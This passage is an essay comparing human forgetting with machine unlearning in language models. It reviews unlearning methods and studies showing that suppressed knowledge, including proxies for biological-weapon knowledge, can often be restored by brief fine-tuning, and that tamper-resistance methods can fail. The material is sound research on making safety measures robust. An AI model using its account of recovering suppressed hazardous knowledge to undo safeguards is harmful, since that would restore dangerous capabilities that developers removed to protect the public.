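Davis and colleagues mention that forgetting can be defined as the inability to retrieve something one could retrieve before, a definition that avoids the dispute. Anyone can observe forgetting in this sense, but it does not show that the trace is gone, since another cue might have worked.

Repeated failure to retrieve a memory with good cues is evidence that it has been lost. To use invented figures, suppose a memory is equally likely to have survived or disappeared, and each cue has a 60 per cent chance of retrieving it if it has survived. After three independent failures, the chance that it has survived drops from 50 per cent to 6 per cent. But if half of surviving memories could not be retrieved by any cue the tester has, three failures would leave a 35 per cent chance of survival, and further failures could never bring it below a third. Behaviour alone therefore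 cannot settle whether a memory is lost unless one assumes that a surviving memory would eventually respond to some available test.

Relearning does not settle whether forgotten memories are lost. If savings measure the fraction of a memory that is left, then within a month Ebbinghaus had lost most of what he learned. But in the Bjorks' theory, the speed of relearning depends on both retrieval strength and storage strength, so savings can fall while storage strength stays the same.

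Physical evidence could be more decisive if supporters of permanence said in advance which change in the brain constitutes storage. In *Aplysia*, they could call the contact points that disappeared retrieval strength and those that remained storage strength. If they classified every change only after seeing whether it lasted, no result could count against their view.

Suppose researchers agreed that storage consists of the connections between engram cells. An experimenter could train mice, label the cells, confirm that both the chamber and the light produced recall, and then wait until the mice had forgotten. There would be strong evidence against permanent storage if the learned connections had disappeared, neither light nor reminders produced recall even though the labelled cells still responded to light, and the mice relearned no faster than untrained mice of the same age. *Engram neurons*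 reports that researchers have used Rac1 to remove strengthened engram synapses completely, which caused forgetting, but this does not show that ordinary forgetting also removes them.

The Bjorks could drop the claim that storage strength never decreases, because their predictions about spacing and relearning would be much the same if it decreased very slowly.

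## Suppression or removal in machine unlearning, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model that is supposed to forget certain data with a second model trained in the same way but without that data. The second model shows how a model behaves when it never had the knowledge, and how quickly it learns that knowledge from scratch. Studies of human forgetting can't make this comparison, because there is no copy of the person who never learned the material.

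Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove or suppress the effects of chosen data or knowledge. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. Most of the important work on unlearning in language models dates from 2023 or later, beginning with an attempt by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich to make a model forget the Harry Potter books.

### Why developers want a model to forget

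A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the text in its training data more probable. It can later reproduce some of that text. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), gives two legal reasons to undo this learning. European data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

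Deleting a document from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. The reliable remedy is to train a new model without the document. Ren and colleagues treat this retrained model as the target, so the aim is to make the unlearned model's outputs as close as possible to those of the retrained one. But retraining a large model for every deletion request costs far too much, so most methods modify the existing model.

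### How the main methods work

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of data. They use a forget set, with examples of what the model should forget, and often a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimizing

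L_forget = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

This can damage everything else the model does, so developers usually add a retention term:

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a measure of how far the model's outputs on that set have moved from the original outputs. The constant λ determines how much weight retention gets.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing even after the text has become extremely unlikely, and the model may collapse. Negative preference optimization reduces this problem. If r is the text's present probability divided by its probability under the original model, the method minimizes

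L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. If β is 1, the push on the log probability is at first as strong as in gradient ascent. It falls to 18 per cent of that strength when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2 per cent when it is a hundredth as likely.

Other methods change the model's internal representations. A model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the activations for forget-set text at chosen layers towards a random direction, while keeping those for retain-set text close to their original values.

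Refusal training is simpler. Developers fine-tune the model to respond to questions about the forget set with an answer such as "I don't know".

### What counts as forgetting

In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods, which include gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, are meant to remove knowledge from the model. Suppression-intended methods, which include RMU and refusal training, are meant only to stop the model from expressing it. The designers' intention is a poor guide to a method's effect, and the survey discusses evidence that many removal-intended methods only suppress knowledge.

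*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. Behavioural suppression stops the model from expressing the targeted knowledge under ordinary prompts. Representation-level attenuation also weakens that knowledge inside the model. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten, and none of the families of methods reviewed achieved it.

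Even a retrained model is an ambiguous standard, because it depends on which data the developers leave out. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and reserves "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour they represent.

They illustrate the difference with a model that has learned to recognize shapes, and a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles, because many other circles remain in its training data. It fails on the star, because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it fails on every circle and every star.

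A correct answer about the forget set therefore doesn't always mean that unlearning failed. If someone asks a company to remove one letter from its training data, a model that has successfully unlearned the letter may still give the letter writer's home town because it learned that from a newspaper. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge needs unlearning in the broader sense, which removes the knowledge whatever its source, and the right control is a model that never saw any document on the subject.

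Untraining also has an exact definition. Training is partly random, so repeating it gives slightly different weights each time. For any set of possible weights, the probability that untraining produces weights in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with untraining and retraining swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 11 per cent. Checking this properly would require many retrained models, so researchers rely on tests that need less computation.

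### Tests of outputs

The easiest test of unlearning is to check whether the model still gives the answer, but *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Using photographs from nine of the classes, they fine-tuned only the final layer and left the earlier layers unchanged. Accuracy on the tenth class fell from 94 per cent to zero, the same as for a control model trained without that class, while accuracy on the other nine fell by less than one percentage point.

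The earlier layers, which extract the features of each picture, had not changed. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same nine classes left accuracy on the tenth at an average of 48 per cent, though it varied widely between runs. Judged by its outputs, the network with unchanged earlier layers appeared to have forgotten more.

Outputs can be just as misleading in language models. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to make Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code. After 100 successive unlearning requests, its accuracy on that material had fallen from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent. Brief fine-tuning on the same material raised it to 80.0 per cent.

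The experimenters compared these figures with the original model, not with a never-trained control, so some of the recovery might have been new learning. Accuracy on the retain set is more informative. It fell from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent during unlearning, then returned to 65.0 per cent after fine-tuning on other material, so most of the lost ability must have survived in some form. The fall also shows that gradient ascent had disrupted the model generally, not just on the forget set.

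### Tests of internal representations

Xu and colleagues also measured how far the model's activations had moved. At each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most, and calculated how far the typical activation had shifted in that plane. They averaged this distance over all layers. The table shows their results for gradient ascent with three step sizes.

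| Size of update step | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Internal distance after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Retain accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133 | 2.1% | 1.8% |

All three models performed very badly after unlearning, but the internal distance distinguished the two that would recover from the one that would not. The third model was not a success, because it had also lost the material it was meant to retain, and a model can fail to relearn simply because it no longer works.

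Xu and colleagues had to compare each unlearned model with its original. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a sign of suppressed knowledge that they could detect from the unlearned model alone. They gave a model a question about Harry Potter and the same question with the identifying names replaced, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to remove much of the effect of the wording. The differences for many such questions should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of Harry Potter, and scatter if it has none.

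One of their measures runs from 0, when all the directions are the same, to 2, when they are most scattered. They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about authors invented for a benchmark called TOFU, whom no model could have learned about. Scatter was higher for the invented authors in all ten models, by an average of 1.2. For each model they used the layer with the clearest separation, but always using the layer 80 per cent of the way through the network worked about as well.

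The comparison shows that the measure separates a very familiar subject from an unknown one, but not what an unlearned model should score if removal had succeeded. To find that score, the researchers would have needed a model trained without Harry Potter, which they considered too expensive.

They then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects: Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's answers no longer overlapped at all with the correct ones, yet the scatter of its activations hardly changed. This is good evidence that its outputs changed much more than its internal representation of the subject.

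The measures were worse at predicting how much knowledge other tests could recover. When the prompt contained examples, more scatter was correlated with less recovery (−0.51), but in two other tests, related measures of scatter were correlated with more recovery (0.45 and 0.48). Peleg and colleagues suggest that the tests rely on different properties of the representation, but they did not check this. Examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing on average with any method, so there was little recovery for the measures to predict in that test.

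### Relearning against a never-trained control

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can restore an answer by making surviving knowledge usable again or by teaching it afresh. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing the model with one that was never trained on the material, much as Ebbinghaus compared relearning an old poem with learning a new one.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), made this comparison with small image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 network on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures. They chose unusual pictures because a network can recognize an ordinary airplane without having seen that particular picture. A control network trained without the 500 pictures classified slightly under half of them correctly.

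Triantafillou and colleagues give a formula for what a network owes to having trained on a particular example:

memorization score = chance of a correct answer if training included the example − chance if it did not

If the original network classifies nearly all the unusual pictures correctly and the control classifies about half correctly, the pictures' average score is about 0.5. Successful untraining should lower the original network's accuracy on these pictures to about half, the same as the control's.

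Several methods seemed to remove what the networks had learned about the 500 pictures, reducing accuracy on them to about the control's level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on the retain set alone. The control stayed at about 50 per cent, but some of the unlearned networks rose to nearly 100 per cent. The retain set contained none of the 500 pictures, so information about them must have survived in the weights. One of the methods that failed this way, circuit breaking, works by changing internal representations.

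The same pattern appeared with unusual pictures from all ten classes, with a larger network and with other collections of photographs. It may not hold in every detail for language models. For example, rounding the weights of an unlearned language model can restore lost knowledge, but rounding did not have that effect in these classifiers.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested very small language models, with 100 million weights. They trained one model on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and a control model on only the English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the control in the same way.

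The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the control, while the new network learned at about the same speed as the control. The result was similar when the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

The experiment shows that a model can produce the same ordinary outputs as a control never trained on Korean and still differ in what it has stored, so testing those outputs could not have revealed the difference. However, the model's faster learning does not show how much Korean remained. It might have kept most of the language, or only some features that made it easier to relearn.

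### Methods that resisted relearning

Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned networks recovered most when unlearning had hardly changed their weights. This finding suggested two new methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The other fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

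*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in language models. Its method adds a term to the training objective to keep unlearned knowledge from returning. The term did little at a weight of 0.0001 but helped at 0.001. At 0.01, accuracy began to fall on questions outside the retain set, and at 1.0, it fell on the retain set too.

Lee and colleagues' result with a new network had suggested another approach: distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. A network that starts with random weights can learn only what those outputs convey, so it may not acquire knowledge that the original model never expresses. Lee and colleagues unlearned models by standard methods and distilled them into new networks. These relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the never-trained control.

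Distillation into a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They call this method UNDO. It starts from

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

and then trains the damaged model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the model starts again from random weights. Resistance and computing costs both rise with α. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the never-trained control, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining would need. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas retraining requires developers to sort all of it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related method that repeatedly blends the weights with random ones.

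UNDO was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a larger, existing model. Lee and colleagues tested it with WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on a general test, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the brief repair stage, which used only 0.015 per cent as much data as the original training. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require testing a longer repair stage.

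Some reports of resistance to relearning are hard to interpret without a control. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports retraining an image-and-text model on 20 per cent of the forgotten visual data. The model's accuracy on questions about that data rose only from 29.3 per cent, its baseline before relearning, to 30.6 per cent. The small gain could mean that the knowledge was gone, or that the unlearning method had made the subject unusually difficult to learn.

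*UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained controls after a short period of relearning. Every unlearned model recovered less than the control with handwritten digits, but more with photographs of celebrities. A model that simply lacked the data should learn it as easily as the control does, so recovering less than the control is not a better form of removal.

Xu and colleagues describe one apparently permanent and selective loss in a language model. Gradient ascent limited to influential weights reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent, and fine-tuning on half the retain set raised it only to 46.9 per cent. But accuracy on the retain set also fell by almost ten points, and the fine-tuning used no data from the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

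Resistance to fine-tuning in one setting may also disappear in another. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and claimed it could withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues found that it added no resistance in their image classifiers.

The strongest resistance in a fairly large language model came from keeping the knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the final stage. Filtering took less than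 1 per cent as much computation as training.

The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about the removed subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. These models are close to controls that never trained on the subject, although a filter can miss relevant documents. They learned the subject slowly, which suggests that the rapid recovery of most unlearned models depends on something left over from the original training.

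### When suppression is enough

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use the excluded information when it was in the prompt. Removing knowledge may therefore be neither sufficient nor necessary, depending on what the developer wants to prevent.

Shankar and colleagues consider behavioural suppression sufficient for copyright under ordinary conditions. The usual concern is that a user will get the model to reproduce a protected text, and a model that never outputs the text does not cause that harm, whatever its weights contain.

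The two surveys disagree about hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues think that suppressing outputs may be enough, while Shankar and colleagues require true forgetting. Whether suppression is enough depends largely on who can change the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users cannot fine-tune them freely, and the company can monitor questions and answers. Suppression is then a reasonable part of protection, although a determined user may still find prompts that defeat it. If anyone can download the weights, the evidence from relearning is a strong reason not to rely on suppression.

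The surveys also disagree about personal data, but in the opposite direction. Shankar and colleagues ask only for a weakened representation, while Ren and colleagues say that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal. If a woman asks a company to erase her address, suppression can keep the address out of its chatbot's answers, but the company may still hold it in a recoverable form.

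## How far the human distinction carries over to trained networks

In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, suppression would leave the woman's address available but inaccessible. Several papers on language models also make this kind of comparison.

The study closest to Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed the model the passage leading up to the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact in four other ways, without the passage. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this measure, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them unless they worked through intermediate steps first. Calderon and colleagues compare the answers that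 models found this way to words on the tip of the tongue.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model usually answered correctly on either of the two tests with the passage, but as known only if it did so on all four of the others. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test, it would be scored as storing 99 per cent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and knowing only 66 per cent (0.9⁴), even if the passage made no difference. Reversed questions, which ask for the subject of a fact instead of its object, provide better evidence of a failure of access. Models produced fewer correct answers to these questions, but recognized the answers just as well in a multiple-choice test.

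Other papers draw on different parts of the psychology:

- *Inside-Out* (2025) also mentions the tip of the tongue, and describes answers that a model fully knew by the paper's measure but did not produce once in 1,000 attempts.
- *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) applies ACT-R to unlearned models, and suggests that their forgetting may come from lower activation or lost connections instead of erasure.
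- Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite Tulving and Pearlstone to explain how a network's old facts can disappear and come back.
- Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, uses savings to ask whether a model has lost a fact or only has less access to it.

| Human memory | Trained network | Source of the comparison |
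|---|---|---|
| Retrieval cue | Prompt | Implicit in Calderon and colleagues |
| Accessibility | Output under the prompts given | Zhou |
| Availability | Information recoverable from the weights | Palit and colleagues |
| Retrieval strength | Current probability of the answer | None of these papers |
| Storage strength | Ease of relearning | None of these papers |

The last two rows extend the comparison to the Bjorks' theory. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (2024) mentions both strengths, but in its summary of human memory. Ease of relearning is an imperfect measure of storage strength because, in the Bjorks' theory, it also depends on retrieval strength. Another possible measure is how slowly a network forgets. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) drew on research on people for the idea that forgetting slows with more training, and concluded, in the words of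 its subtitle, that networks "forget to forget".

Prompts are fairly good analogues of retrieval cues. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that six unlearning methods targeting knowledge in one language also made it less accessible in other languages, but by a smaller amount. A question in another language can therefore succeed where the original question fails. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that any claim that information is unrecoverable must specify the means of access it covers. The same requirement applies to claims that a human memory is unrecoverable.

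### Savings without a surviving trace

Suppose developers make a model forget a composer's biography. A never-trained model needs 200 steps of fine-tuning to answer 90 per cent of questions about his life, and the unlearned model needs 40. The saving is

100 × (200 − 40) / 200 = 80 per cent

This does not mean that four-fifths of the biography is still in the weights, because the unlearned model also has related knowledge that makes the biography easier to learn. The comparison model lacks that knowledge. When the developers trained it, they left out the biography and everything about the composer's colleagues and the concert halls where he worked.

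To measure the effect of related knowledge, the developers train a third model on the related material but not on the biography. If it needs 120 steps, related knowledge accounts for 80 of the 160 steps saved. A surviving trace could explain the other 80, which are 40 per cent of the original 200. If the third model needed only 40 steps, related knowledge could explain the whole saving.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. They wanted to imitate people adopted from abroad in early childhood, who no longer speak their first language but can relearn its sounds unusually quickly. After a switch from German to French, a model's accuracy in German fell to 25.9 per cent, about the same as when it received shuffled audio. Yet models that had lost a language relearned it 14 per cent faster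 than control models learned it for the first time.

The control models had started with a related language, such as English instead of German. They also showed traces that helped with German sounds, so some of what survived was not specific to German. But models that had started with the lost language still relearned it faster than the controls. Much of this advantage depended on the earliest layers, which process simple features of sound, and it shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced those layers with ones from a model that had never switched languages. The models had apparently kept little of German's higher-level structure.

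Zhou looked for savings on single facts by training copies of a language model with about 1.5 billion weights on invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Some copies learned the right answer, some learned a wrong answer, and others learned the name and the answer in separate sentences that never connected them. Zhou then trained all the copies on the same series of new facts. After 100 steps, when the facts learned correctly had lost most of their advantage, Zhou taught each copy the right answers.

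Averaged over the early updates, the odds of the right answer grew by a factor about 1.19 times as large for facts the model had learned before as for facts whose parts it had met separately. Earlier training on a wrong answer to the same question gave no such advantage, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result, although the wrong answer may also have interfered with relearning. Facts the model had learned before took about 18 per cent fewer updates to teach than wholly new ones, a reduction of 0.7 from nearly four.

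The previously learned facts still had a head start larger than the saving when relearning began, but the saving remained after Zhou adjusted for this. This is reasonable evidence that the link between a name and its answer left a trace, although the effect was small and was measured in only one model.

### Testing a memory without changing it

Taking a test strengthens a person's memory, but answering a question does not change a language model's weights. Answering strengthens what the model knows only if someone then trains it on its own answers. Researchers can therefore give the same model a thousand prompts without changing it. They can also retrain a separate copy for each fact, as Zhou did.

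Researchers can also look inside a network to find out why it fails. Palit and colleagues trained a small network on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with answers from separate lists. They then trained it only on new people, whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and later slowly declined.

The collapse occurred because the quickest way to improve performance on the new people was to favour B's list for everyone. As an invented example, suppose the network gives a person in A a score of 5 for the right city, 3 for another city on A's list and 1 for each city on B's list. If training adds 5 to every city on B's list, the network will give a wrong answer, but the right city will still have the highest score on A's list. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this shared change, the collapse disappeared.

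The recovery occurred because the network keeps its internal states at a fixed overall size, so a large shared change leaves little room for whatever distinguishes one person from another. Once the network had learned the new people individually, the shared change made its answers about them worse too, so further training reversed it.

Palit and colleagues also edited OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model that had lost old facts while learning new ones. They removed one direction from the change that training had made to each block of weights, which largely restored the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

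Like the light that made amnesic mice freeze, these edits might replace lost information as well as reveal hidden information, because they move the model back towards its earlier state. But the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the point in training when it knew as many new ones, so the edit did more than reverse the training. The small network's unaided recovery is better evidence of hidden information, because the new biographies contained nothing about the people in A.

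The other advantage of working with networks is that researchers can compare a network with a control that was never trained on the material in question, but they cannot always define such a control. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a general ability, such as detecting edges in pictures, may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out.

### How networks lose knowledge

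The assumption that storage is permanent cannot hold for networks in general, because overwriting all of a model's weights with random numbers erases everything it learned. Ordinary training can also cause lasting loss, though more slowly. Palit and colleagues attribute the slow decline after the recovery to small, accumulating changes that affect each old fact differently.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an artificial grammar. Researchers fine-tuned a model on sequences that did not use some of the rules it had learned. The model soon stopped using those rules in its own output, but it could still interpret them in context and use them to make predictions. This ability deteriorated only after much longer training.

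A trained network left on a disk for ten years will give the same probabilities for the same prompt, so it neither forgets through disuse nor recovers with rest. In Postman, Stark and Fraser's experiment, people's recall of the first list improved after they had stopped learning, whereas the recovery in Palit and colleagues' network depended on further training.

People lose access to memories because other memories compete and the cues around them change. Ordinary fine-tuning is somewhat similar, because a network forgets old facts as a side effect of learning new ones. Machine unlearning is less similar, because the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can directly lower the probability of answers that developers choose to suppress. A model's failure on the prompts used in unlearning is even weaker evidence that the information is gone than a person's failure to recall something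 when cued, because the developers trained the model to fail on those prompts.

Deliberate suppression might be a closer human parallel. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likens its method to experiments in which people repeatedly stop a cue from bringing a memory to mind and later find the memory harder to recall. But psychologists disagree about what suppression does to a memory. *Temporarily Unavailable* (2019) argues that inhibition makes a memory unavailable by weakening it regardless of the cue, but that the effect is usually temporary. Tulving and Pearlstone's terms do not allow for an unavailable memory that comes back by itself, so they do not fully describe human suppression either.

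### Testing the Bjorks' rule in a network

According to the Bjorks, the less accessible of two equally well-stored items gains more from restudy. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly in a trained network, although several are related:

- *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) describes a model of human memory in which each new presentation raises an item's activation to a set level, so a faded item gets a larger boost. The model assumes something like the rule and does not test it.
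- In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), a simulated memory retained 99 per cent of facts after widely spaced repetitions and 23 per cent after massed ones. The paper acknowledges that the spaced facts may have done better only because their last repetition was more recent.
- Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, cite the Bjorks' work. They repeatedly reset the later layers of an image classifier and retrained it. On one collection of flower pictures, accuracy on new pictures reached 70.9 per cent, compared with 66.9 per cent after the same amount of uninterrupted training. They did not measure whether the items the network had forgotten most gained most from retraining.

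Zhou's adjustment for the head start comes closest to testing the Bjorks' rule. If the rule applied, facts that had kept less of their advantage should have shown larger savings, which would give a negative slope. In the main experiment, the slopes for the three training runs were −0.18, −0.04 and 0.01, so any relationship was weak. Zhou draws no conclusion from the slopes, and the facts may have differed in ways other than accessibility.

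A better test would change accessibility while keeping everything the network had learned about individual facts the same. The shared change that Palit and colleagues found makes this possible:

1. Train a network on A and B, then on new people with answers from B's list, until recall of A collapses.
2. Make two copies of the network and remove the shared change from one of them. A is then accessible in that copy and inaccessible in the other, but the changes to individual facts are the same in both.
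3. Retrain both copies for the same number of steps on the same randomly chosen half of A's facts. Then remove whatever is left of the shared change from both copies.
4. Train both copies on the same unrelated facts, and test recall of A at intervals.

The rule predicts that the restudied facts will have a larger and more lasting advantage over the other half of A in the copy where A was inaccessible. The other half is needed for comparison because restudy might only undo the shared change, making all of A easier to recall without strengthening any single fact.

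One reason to expect a positive result is that, in the most basic form of training, the push on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. The push is nine times as strong when p is 0.1 as when it is 0.9. A positive result might therefore reflect only this error correction, and would do little to explain why people benefit from forgetting. A negative result would be more surprising, and might mean that the stronger push had undone the shared change instead of strengthening the individual facts.
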